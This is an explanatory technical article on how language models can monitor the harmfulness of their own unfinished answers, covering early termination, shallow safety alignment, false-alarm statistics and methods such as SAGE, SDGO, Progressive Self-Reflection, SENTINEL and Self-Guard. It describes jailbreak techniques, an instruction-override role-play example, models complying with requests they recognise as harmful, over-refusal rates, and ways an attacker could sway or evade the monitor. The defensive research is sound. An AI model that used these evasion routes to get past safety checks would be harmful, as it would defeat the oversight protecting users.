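# Training language models to judge the harmfulness of their own unfinished answers

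## What it means to check an answer while it is being written

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer users' requests and decline harmful ones. Chat models don't always decline, because some wordings, known as jailbreaks, get them to answer requests they would refuse if asked plainly. Developers therefore add other checks, some of which run on the answer while the model is still writing it. In early termination, the system stops the answer if the text turns harmful and usually shows a fixed refusal in place of the rest. Either a guard model or a self-monitor can judge whether the text is harmful. A guard model is a separate model used only to label queries or answers as safe or unsafe. A self-monitor is the generating model itself or a lightly tuned copy of it. Self-monitors are attractive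 partly because they need less computation, since the generating model has already processed the conversation and a guard model has to process it again.

### Before, during and after

A chat model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Call the user's request, the query or prompt, $x$. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats, so that the token at position $t$ depends on the query and on everything already written:

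$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At every step there is thus a partial response, $y_{\le t}$, which a program can inspect before the next token exists.

A system can judge safety from the query alone, before the model starts to answer. This takes little compute, but the query does not determine what the model will write. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any model, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven. The gap between these percentages somewhat exaggerates the weakness of query checks. Many of the "safe" answers were presumably refusals, so users would have lost little if a query check had blocked those prompts. Two of the four datasets also used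 "malicious" for attempts to override a model's instructions, not for requests for harmful content.

Judging an answer after it is finished gives the judge the most information, but by then the user has either had to wait for the whole text or has already read it.

The check during generation falls between these. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the options as a schedule of positions, or checkpoints, $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma_K \le T$, at which the system scores an answer of length $T$. Checking every token means $K = T$, checking only the finished answer means $K = 1$ with $\gamma_1 = T$, and checking at the end of each sentence is in between.

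### The monitor and its stopping rule

A monitor is a function that takes the query and the first $t$ tokens of the answer and returns a probability of harm, $s_t = m(x, y_{\le t})$, between 0 and 1. To act on it one needs a threshold $\lambda$, and the system stops at the first checkpoint where the score reaches it:

$$\tau = \min\{t \in \{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_K\} : s_t \ge \lambda\}$$

If no checkpoint qualifies, the whole answer goes through. Some monitors score safety instead of harm and raise an alarm when the score falls below the threshold, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026). Statisticians call $\tau$ a stopping time, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects it to the older problem of detecting a change in a stream of data. The term means that the decision at $t$ may use only what exists at $t$.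 A monitor therefore can't follow the rule "stop just before the first harmful sentence", because that sentence hasn't been written yet.

### Harmful so far, or harmful in the end

What should the probability be a probability of? There are two answers, and people often run them together.

A monitor can judge whether the text so far is already harmful, or predict whether the finished answer will be. In the first task, the label is 0 until the text becomes harmful and 1 from then on, and the monitor has to find where the label changes. The second task can call for a warning earlier. For example, if a user asks how to break into a house and the answer so far reads "To open the back door, first", the text contains nothing harmful yet, but a harmful continuation is likely. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the first task boundary detection and the second forecasting.

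Forecasting has an exact definition. Let $H$ be the harm score of a complete answer, between 0 and 1. The forecast is its average over the ways the answer could go on:

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[H \mid x, y_{\le t}]$$

Before the first token, $h_0$ is the average harm of this model's answers to this query. At the last token, $h_T$ is the harm of the answer it wrote. In between, the forecasts form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next forecast equals the current one, so a correct forecast changes only when a token gives new information about the harm of the finished answer. The forecast also depends on which model is writing, because the same six words should get a lower number if the model tends to back out of a harmful answer at that point than if it tends to continue.

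The shortcut of copying the finished answer's label onto every earlier position matches neither target. Kavumba and colleagues point out that it marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they start a harmful answer.

The choice between the targets depends on when the user sees the text. If the system holds back each sentence until it passes, boundary detection loses little, because the user never sees the harmful sentence. If tokens go straight to the screen, a boundary detector can't act until the user has already seen harmful text. A forecaster can act sooner, but it will sometimes stop an answer that would have ended harmlessly, even when its probabilities are exactly right.

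### Why refusals leave something to check

Evidence since 2024 indicates that safety training acts mostly on the start of an answer, so a check halfway through could still be useful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the trained Llama model opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base models answered harmfully 68.6% of the time (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma). Starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reproduced most of the effect of safety training, cutting those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%.

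The same team then measured how much the trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's at each token of harmful answers. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once several tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the trained models produced further harmful content more than half the time.

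Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example answers do not give harmful advice for a paragraph and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and if nearly all of those begin with a refusal, later positions get hardly any correction. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, states the problem as a theorem. The training signal at position $t$ equals the covariance between the forecast $h_t$ and the change in the token's log-probability as the model's parameters change. If the first $k$ tokens determine whether the answer is harmful, $h_t$ stops changing after $k$, the covariance is zero, and later positions get no signal however long training runs. This premise is strong, since real answers can become harmful late. For such answers, Young has a weaker result, that the signal at a position shrinks as the position explains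 less of the variation in harm. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, find the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence falls from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. They attribute it to gradients that weaken along the answer regardless of its content. Under either explanation, the later tokens stay close to the base model.

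Newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that their refusal rates fell from near 100% to below 10% once 25 tokens of a harmful answer were in place. Qi and colleagues had proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this helped at first, but refusals fell to about 40% after 500 harmful tokens. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects work that finds safety behaviour similarly concentrated inside the network, including a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that 5% of neurons carry over 90% of the causal effect on it. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallow training as the norm. Its method has the model write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies, which moves the effect of training away from the opening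 words of a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues report that a model can recognise that its answer is harmful even when it fails to refuse midway, and that the internal signal of this harm grows clearer as the answer gets longer.

### The measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful answers that set off the alarm |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless answers that set off the alarm |
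| Precision | Share of alarms that fall on harmful answers |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold moves |
| Defence success rate | Share of harmful test requests that end without a harmful answer reaching the user |
| Over-refusal | Declining or stopping a request that was in fact harmless |
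| Detection position | How far into the answer the first alarm comes, as a fraction of its length |

Because harmful answers are rare, accuracy and false alarm rate can make a monitor look better than it is. In Mishra and colleagues' test set, 3.56% of 6,998 answers were harmful, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right more than 96% of the time. Their best classifier, a version of Meta's guard model Llama Guard that they tuned on their own data, had a recall of 0.876 and a precision of 0.749, for an F1 of 0.807. It caught about 218 of the 249 harmful answers and flagged about 73 harmless ones. That is a false alarm rate of only 1.1%, but a quarter of all alarms were wrong. AUPRC also doesn't depend on a single threshold. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUPRC of about the share of harmful answers, here 0.036, and the tuned Llama Guard scored 0.885.

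The defence success rate measures the model and the monitor together. Qi and colleagues report its complement, the attack success rate. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests unaided and the monitor catches five of the other ten, the defence success rate is 95%, while the monitor's recall is 50%. Over-refusal rates also combine the model's refusals with the monitor's. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, with no monitor attached, already refused 14.0% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, so only refusals beyond those should count against a monitor.

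Detection position needs the most careful interpretation. Schirmer and colleagues average it over the harmful answers that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the blatant cases can look very quick. Answer length also distorts it. Yu and colleagues' guard needed roughly 22 or 23 tokens on each of two benchmarks, calculated from the detection position and the number of tokens saved. That was 26.69% of the answer on one benchmark and 4.67% on the other because the second benchmark's answers were longer, so the gap doesn't show a large difference in difficulty.

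### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks repeatedly gets repeated chances to be wrong. Say the chance of a false alarm at a single check is 0.5%, and a harmless answer goes through 40 checks. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{40} \approx 0.18$$

About 18% of harmless answers would stop partway. To bring that back to 0.5%, the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer at each check would have to be about 1 in 8,000.

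In practice, the checks are correlated. Each partial response contains the one before it plus a few tokens, so whatever misled the monitor at one checkpoint is still there at the next. If the errors coincided perfectly, 40 checks would wrongly flag no more responses than one, and the rate would stay at 0.5%. A given monitor's actual rate usually lies between 0.5% and 18%, and can't be worked out from the per-check rate alone. Correlation also bunches the errors, so the same harmless chemistry question may be wrongly flagged every time somebody asks it.

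Measurements suggest that false alarms accumulate seriously over repeated checks. Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as wrongly flagged if any check flags it. On their own test set, in which answers include written-out reasoning, the guard model WildGuard reached an F1 of 95.4% on finished answers. When it checked answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.15% of the safe ones at least once. Some of these false alarms come from accumulation, and some from showing fragments to a guard trained on complete answers. Yu and colleagues' own guard, which was also trained on fragments, wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers across five benchmarks.

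A common fix is to require two alarms in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues do in most of their tests. This would cut the 18% to about 0.1% if errors were independent, but it helps much less when they are strongly correlated, because one false alarm then tends to be followed by another. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator choose how many tokens must look harmful before generation stops. As with requiring two alarms, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers.

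It is sounder to set the threshold using whole answers. This means running every check on a sample of harmless answers, recording the highest harm score each answer reaches, and choosing $\lambda$ so that few enough of these maxima reach it. Schirmer and colleagues use a version with a small correction for sample size, in which at most 49 of 999 harmless answers may set off the alarm if the target is 5%. The checks need not be independent, because the maxima already reflect any correlation between them, but the answers in use must resemble those in the sample. If answers get longer or checkpoints closer together, there are more chances for a false alarm, and the threshold needs to be set again.

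An early-stopping result therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a guard that interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers as they stream, but notes that the threshold was picked for early interception and that a deployment with a strict limit on false alarms would have to accept lower recall. How much lower depends on the score the monitor uses. With false alarms held to the target, Schirmer and colleagues got recall close to 1 from a monitor trained to score individual tokens, while recall with Llama Guard, on a different set of conversations, stayed below 0.8.

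## Asking an ordinary chat model whether its text is harmful

The simplest self-monitor is the chat model itself, asked whether its text is harmful. Chat models often label a request as harmful when asked to judge it, yet answer the same request when given it as an instruction. If the model can already make the judgement, a developer may only need to ask for it at the right moment, or train the model to act on it.

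### Requests that models recognise and still answer

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in five openly available models. They used 500 prompts made with ReNeLLM, a jailbreak method that rewords a harmful request and hides it in a harmless-looking task, such as filling in the empty cells of a table. Each model received every prompt once as an ordinary request and once as a text to label harmful or harmless. A GPT model judged the answers.

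| Model | Prompts it labelled harmful | Prompts it did not answer harmfully | Prompts it labelled harmful but answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models recognised more of the prompts than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama also answered more of them harmfully. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and found a gap between recognising harmful requests and defending against them in almost all of the seven models. Its headline result is again for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which recognised 100% of the harmful requests and defended against 21%. The two papers aren't independent, since Peng Ding led both teams and both used 500 ReNeLLM prompts.

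All 500 prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would score 100% too. Ding also chose ReNeLLM because it often succeeds, which makes the gap look larger than it would for a typical attack. But the gap also appears with other attacks. With DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction, Llama 3.1 8B recognised every request but defended against 34% of them.

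To look for a cause, the first team compared hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each token. They took the vector at the end of each prompt and reduced it to two dimensions. Plainly worded harmful requests and harmless requests fell on opposite sides of a line. Jailbreak wording shifted harmful requests towards the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge safety shifted them back. The team also deleted tokens to see which affected the output most. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the 15 most influential tokens covered 33% of the original harmful request when the model was judging, but only 16% when it was answering. So the output seems to depend more on the request itself when the model is judging, and more on the surrounding task when it is answering. These correlations don't establish that the shift in hidden states causes the harmful answers.

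The same paper proposes a fix called SAGE, which needs no training. It puts a fixed set of instructions before the user's request, under which the model should look for harmful content, break nested tasks into their parts, refuse if any part is harmful and otherwise help. The model does this in one pass and writes only the refusal or the answer. Averaged over seven jailbreak methods, the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase fell from 74% to 5% for Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 1% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 57% to 1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

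Both halves of the prompt matter. On two of the attacks, Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 84% when Ding and colleagues removed the instructions for analysing the request, and to 87% when they removed the instructions on what to do about harm. Evidently, a model can look for harm and still answer unless the prompt links its answer to what it finds. Ratings of Gemma's answers to ordinary requests fell only slightly, from 4.70 to 4.42 out of 5. But those requests were mostly general questions, exam questions and school mathematics, which are unlikely to be mistaken for harmful requests. SAGE also checks only the query, so it can't react if the answer later becomes harmful.

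### Turning the model's judgement into a reward

SDGO, short for Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization, uses the judgement during training instead. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to write the answers with higher rewards. In SDGO the model also acts as the judge. It reads a request and an answer, labels each as harmful or safe, and decides whether the answer is appropriate. A program converts these verdicts into a reward:

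| Label for the request | Label for the answer | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the appropriateness verdict, the model could earn a good reward by refusing everything. With it, refusing a harmless request earns −0.5. A vague but harmless reply to a harmful request earns −1, because the judging prompt requires a clear refusal.

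The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes eight, and the algorithm converts each reward $s_i$ into an advantage using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the eight rewards:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model labels a jailbreak prompt harmful, refuses properly in two answers and complies in six. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each refusal gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each harmful answer about −0.6. Training then makes the refusals more likely. If all eight answers comply, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, so the method only works if the model refuses at least occasionally.

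Ding and colleagues gave requests that the model labelled harmful rewards of ±1, and others ±0.5, so that the harmful ones would carry more weight in training. But the formula divides by the standard deviation, which cancels that difference whenever a request gets the same label in all eight judgements. The request label then matters mainly because it determines whether a refusal counts as appropriate.

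Training ran for three rounds of 2,000 prompts, mixing harmless and harmful requests with and without jailbreak wording. In each round, the model from the previous round supplied the verdicts. On 480 new prompts that used the same four jailbreak methods as the training data, attack success fell from 34% to 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a second test set, which combined new harmful requests with familiar attacks and included two attacks absent from training, the rates fell from 28% to 0% and from 51% to 3%. The outside judge matters because a model that grades itself could learn to write answers that pass its own grading without being less harmful.

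Over-refusal rose slightly. On XSTest's harmless but dangerous-looking questions, Llama's refusals went from 6% to 10% and Qwen's from 2% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on both over-refusal (12% for Llama and 17% for Qwen) and attack success on the 480 prompts (4% and 6%).

Recognition apparently improved as well, although SDGO trains only the answers and not the verdicts. Ding and colleagues report attack success and the two kinds of mismatch between recognising and refusing. From these figures, one can calculate the share of harmful prompts that each model recognised. On the 480 prompts, that share rose from about 72% to 100% for Llama and from about 75% to 99% for Qwen. Because every prompt was again harmful, we can't tell from these results whether the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just readier to call things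 harmful. The small rise in over-refusal is compatible with either.

### Asking about the finished answer

SDGO needs no separate harmfulness check after training. The older alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks its answers while it is in use. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) pasted each finished answer into a new prompt and had a model reply yes or no to whether it contained harmful content. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers each from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, then had both models judge both sets.

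GPT-3.5 was 99% accurate on its own answers and 100% accurate on Llama 2's when the question came after the text. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including steps for opening a spreadsheet, when the question came first, but 9% when the text came first. Its recall hardly changed, at 96% and 98%. It was much worse at judging GPT-3.5's answers, wrongly flagging 38% even with the text first. A model that judges its own text well may therefore judge another model's text poorly.

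These results overstate how well the method would work in use. Phute and colleagues picked explicitly harmful answers by hand for Llama 2, and half of the test answers were harmful. If only 3.56% were harmful, as in Mishra and colleagues' test set, about 71% of the answers Llama 2 flagged would be harmless, based on its better result.

The SAGE experiments re-tested this method on newer models and attacks. Average attack success fell from 57% to 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 74% to 25% for Gemma 2 9B and from 67% to 29% for Qwen2.5 7B. The hardest attack to stop was CodeAttack, which turns a harmful request into a coding task. It still succeeded 86% of the time against Gemma and 82% against Qwen. False alarms also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 69% to 50%, because the system replaces a flagged answer with a refusal.

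Checking finished answers is also slow. On a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, it took Gemma 27 seconds per request, compared with 7 for SAGE. When a request is harmful, Gemma writes a complete harmful answer and then judges it, while SAGE can refuse in a sentence.

### Asking every 32 tokens

Asking partway through avoids writing the whole harmful answer. Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, call their version Progressive Self-Reflection. It works as follows:

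1. The model writes $K$ tokens of its answer. In the main experiments $K$ is 32.
2. The system pauses generation and inserts "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", followed by an unfinished sentence about the text so far that ends in "is".
3. The model doesn't write out a verdict. The system reads the probabilities it assigns to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
4. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the system removes the inserted question, records this point as safe and lets the model continue.
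5. If "harmful" is more probable, the system deletes the answer back to the last safe point. The model then writes a new continuation, or the system supplies a safe reply.
6. The loop repeats for up to $N$ checks or until the answer ends.

In terms of the monitor described earlier, the harm score is the normalised probability

$$s_t = \frac{p(\text{harmful})}{p(\text{harmful}) + p(\text{harmless})}$$

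and the threshold is 0.5. The difference from early termination is that an alarm need not end the answer. If a harmless question leads the model into one bad sentence, backtracking can save the rest. But a safe point is only a place where the text looked harmless. If nearly every continuation from there is harmful, trying again won't help much. The experiments also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so rewriting from an unchanged starting point would reproduce the flagged text. In that setting, the safe reply has to do much of the work.

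The first check brings most of the benefit when the harm is plain. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that Phan and colleagues used with openings meant to draw a harmful answer, one check cut the rate of harmful answers from 77.5% to 11.1% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Checking to the end of the answer cut it to 5.9%. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the rate went from 44.4% to 6.8% with one check and 3.2% with checks to the end. Attacks that disguise the request require more patience, as the results for Llama show:

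| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No checks | 1 check | 8 checks | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (long role-play prompts found by automated search) | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 80.5% | 65.8% | 30.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepInception | 86.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| CodeChameleon (an encrypted request with code to decrypt it) | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| Language games | 88.6% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 46.2% |

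A single check covers only the first 32 tokens, and a disguised answer may contain little harm by then. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. But even when checks continued to the end of the answer, most CodeChameleon attacks succeeded. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can catch only what the model itself recognises as harmful. One response is to train the model's judgement, as Self-Guard and SafeProbing do. Self-Guard trains a model to label its finished answers, and the SafeProbing paper compares its method with untrained self-evaluation.

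The checks barely changed scores on mathematics, exam questions and summaries. Llama's MMLU score was 60.8% without checks and between 60.0% and 61.2% with them. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but these tasks are a weak test of false alarms on harmless questions about poisons or explosives, where an unadjusted threshold of 0.5 might do much worse.

More checks take more time, so Phan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to choose how many to run. Its input is the main model's hidden state for the prompt. They made the training data by running the checks on harmful and harmless prompts and recording how many it took to raise the first alarm. For harmless prompts, they set the correct number to zero. The network learned to predict these numbers by minimising squared error.

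Progressive Self-Reflection measures attack success on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, with the first ten tokens of a compliant answer already in place. It measures time separately, on harmless summarisation. For Llama, the adaptive version, in which a network predicts from the query how many checks to run, had 8% attack success and took about 4,000 seconds, while one fixed check had 10% and took 4,822 seconds. For Qwen, the adaptive version got below 3% in 2,752 seconds, while two fixed checks took nearly 4,220 seconds to reach the same level of safety. However, if a prompt makes the network predict zero, the answer gets no checks. The method then depends on a judgement of the query, a weakness that checking during generation was supposed to avoid.

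Phan and colleagues also compared Progressive Self-Reflection with separate guard models on Qwen2.5 14B. With checks continuing to the end of the answer, it left fewer harmful answers than NVIDIA's NemoGuard on two of six sets of harmful requests, more on three and the same number on one. NemoGuard requires keeping another 8-billion-parameter model in memory, so performing nearly as well is a good result for self-checking. On CodeChameleon, however, Meta's PromptGuard stopped every attack by checking only the query, while Progressive Self-Reflection let 31% through. On HEx-PHI, PromptGuard had almost no effect. An encrypted prompt is easy to recognize as an attack even when its meaning is hard to work out, so checking the query and checking the answer can cover different cases.

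### Checking every ten tokens without a question

SENTINEL, a more recent system introduced by Chen, Wang and colleagues in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), also makes periodic checks but doesn't ask the model whether its text is harmful. It relies on the idea that a jailbreak prompt and a harmful answer usually have the real request in common. If the prompt surrounds a request for bomb instructions with a page of role-play, the answer will still be about bombs. SENTINEL therefore looks for matching parts of the prompt and answer, and discards much of the rest before judging harm.

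It checks every ten tokens, at most ten times, so it covers the first 100 tokens. At each check it divides the prompt and partial response into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens and represents each window by its average hidden state. It then chooses weights $p$ for the prompt's windows and $q$ for the answer's windows, each summing to 1, by minimising

$$p^\top D_{xy}\,q - \alpha\left(p^\top D_{xx}\,p + q^\top D_{yy}\,q\right)$$

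$D_{xy}$ contains the squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, so the first term favours pairs with similar meanings. $D_{xx}$ and $D_{yy}$ contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting those terms rewards variety and stops all the weight from going to one matching pair. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.25.

SENTINEL shortens the text by keeping only tokens with high weights. It does this with five cut-offs and selects two dissimilar versions. It then runs the model on both and measures how far the hidden states point along a "refusal direction". Chen and colleagues calculate this direction beforehand from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. If the mean score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer and adds a refusal. The method needs labelled requests to find the direction, but no jailbreak examples or changes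 to the model's weights.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, SENTINEL kept attack success at or below 7.3% for all four models and seven attacks. Success with GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, fell from 44.7% to 0.7% on Llama 3 8B, and success with AutoDAN fell from 90.3% to 0.7% on Mistral 7B. The average check time ranged from 0.17 seconds on the short GCG prompts to 0.43 seconds on the long AutoDAN ones. The four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so attacks on current models may be harder to catch.

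SENTINEL also raises more false alarms than its result on ordinary questions suggests. Chen and colleagues set the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts. With Llama 3, wrong refusals rose from 0.8% to 3.1% on ordinary questions and from 7.4% to 29.7% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions close to the boundary with harmful ones. With Mistral, the OR-Bench rate rose from 1.7% to 24.7%. Other strong defences did worse, and one refused 67.9% of OR-Bench questions with Mistral.

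### When the text sways the judge

The main objection to asking a chat model whether text is harmful is that the model processes the text in the same way as the question. A jailbreak that causes the model to answer a harmful request may also cause it to ignore the safety check or give the wrong verdict.

Chen and colleagues give evidence for this from Intention Analysis, an earlier method that prompts a model to identify the purpose of a query before answering it. In one version, the model identifies the purpose and answers in a single reply. In one example, the user told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and play an unrestricted version of itself, and the model skipped the safety judgement and began to give the harmful instructions. In another version, the model gives the purpose in a first reply and the answer in a second. When the user asked for a post against masks and vaccines,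 the model properly refused in the second reply, but the first already contained the post. A system that showed or stored the first reply would have leaked the content the check was meant to prevent.

The measured failures follow the same pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two-reply version allowed only 1.0% of GCG attacks, but 9.3% of AutoDAN attacks and 8.7% of those from GPTFuzz, which also uses elaborate role-play. SENTINEL allowed 2.3%, 0.3% and 0.7% respectively. The prompted judge did slightly better than SENTINEL against a short string of odd tokens and much worse against long persuasive passages. But SENTINEL both removes much of the surrounding text and reads a hidden state instead of asking for a verdict, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also tests judgements of the query, not of an unfinished answer, so it supports the objection to mid-answer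 questions only by analogy.

Prompt wording can reduce the problem. In the SAGE tests on Gemma 2, AutoDAN succeeded 38% of the time against Intention Analysis and never against SAGE, although both methods put the safety instruction and the user's text in one prompt. The role-play attack GPTFuzzer still succeeded 18% of the time against SAGE. Both attacks were designed to get past the model's refusals. An attacker who knew about the harmfulness check could write text to influence it, perhaps by making the model describe its answer as a harmless safety lesson every few lines.

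The text the judge reads also matters. LLM Self Defense shows the judge only the finished answer, so the user's persuasion can influence it only through words that the model repeats. Progressive Self-Reflection inserts its question during generation, while the jailbreak prompt is still in the context. Its high failure rate on CodeChameleon could mean that the prompt swayed the judgement, or that the model did not recognise the disguised text as harmful. Asking the model to judge the same partial responses with and without the original prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

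Dropping the question doesn't fully remove the objection, because an attacker can also try to manipulate hidden states. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to Vicuna 7B, an older open chat model, who optimised 20 added input vectors to make SENTINEL give low weights to the harmful words. When the attacker optimised only for a compliant opening, the weighting failed, but the answers drifted off topic and the attack's success rate stayed between 3.0% and 6.7%. When the attacker also optimised for harmful content, the weighting again picked out the request, and the success rate was between 4.3% and 5.3%. However, the attack targeted the word weighting and not the refusal-direction score used to decide whether to stop, so an attacker who optimised against both would be a harder test.

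## Training a model to label its finished answer

Training can make a model check its answers for harm by default, so the check depends less on an instruction that a jailbreak can override. In the earliest systems of this kind, the model writes its whole answer and adds a harmfulness label, and a small program then uses the label to determine what the user sees.

### Learning to add a tag

*Self-Guard* (2023) trains a model to end every answer with the word "harmful" or "harmless" in square brackets. The training has two stages, because the model must learn what the tags mean and learn to write one every time.

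The first stage uses 7,000 online comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that includes a toxicity score for each one. Half are the most toxic comments in the dataset, and half are randomly chosen from those scored zero. The team gave a language model each comment with its correct label and asked it to explain the label. The model being trained then learned to produce the explanation, followed by a fixed conclusion such as "Therefore, the content is harmful." Toxic comments are convenient because so many already have labels, but they are an imperfect stand-in for harmful answers, since a harmful answer, such as a recipe for poison, can be calm and polite.

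The second stage trains the model on questions and answers. The team generated 1,200 harmful questions with GPT-3.5 and kept 447 after removing near-duplicates and questions close to those in the test set. Since a safety-trained model normally refuses such questions, they used a jailbreak that told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely", then deleted that word. They added 447 harmless questions from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, choosing those worded most like the harmful ones. They tagged each answer as harmful or harmless. In training and in use, the text before the user's question includes the instruction "Please always examine if your response is harmful" and names the two tags.

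If $i$ is this instruction, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $t$ the tag, the second stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid i, q) - \log p_\theta(t \mid i, q, a)$$

The second term trains the self-monitor, which can use the answer as evidence, whereas a model that refuses at the outset has only the question. The first term makes the model more likely to write harmful answers, because $a$ is harmful in half of the examples. This is partly by design, since Self-Guard encourages the model to answer everything in detail and relies on the tag for safety. But anyone who runs the model without the filter also gets the harmful answers.

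*SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the work, gives the filter as a few lines of code. If the answer ends in the harmless tag, the filter deletes the tag and delivers the answer; if it ends in the harmful tag, the filter sends a fixed message instead. If there is no tag, the filter issues a warning, but the code doesn't specify what happens to the answer. This could matter in practice because an answer that reaches a length limit stops before its tag.

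The models needed the second stage to add tags at all, while the first stage mostly made the tags more accurate. Skipping the first stage raised attack success on a set of common jailbreaks from 5.20% to 9.75% for Vicuna v1.1 and from 7.15% to 18.85% for Vicuna v1.5. The first stage didn't help Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, resist these attacks.

### What the tag catches

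That set consists of 200 harmful questions, each asked plainly and with nine jailbreaks. Self-Guard did far better than a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Model | Attack success with no defence | With the prompt | With Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna v1.1 7B | 61.10% | 44.00% | 5.20% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 57.80% | 41.85% | 7.15% |

The test overstated the remaining failures because it counted an attack as successful if the model tagged its answer harmless, even when the tag was right. For instance, when asked how to make intolerant views more acceptable, Vicuna recommended empathy and careful listening. Three doctoral students reviewed the 143 answers behind the 7.15%. After their corrections, Self-Guard came within 0.3 percentage points of Llama 2 Chat.

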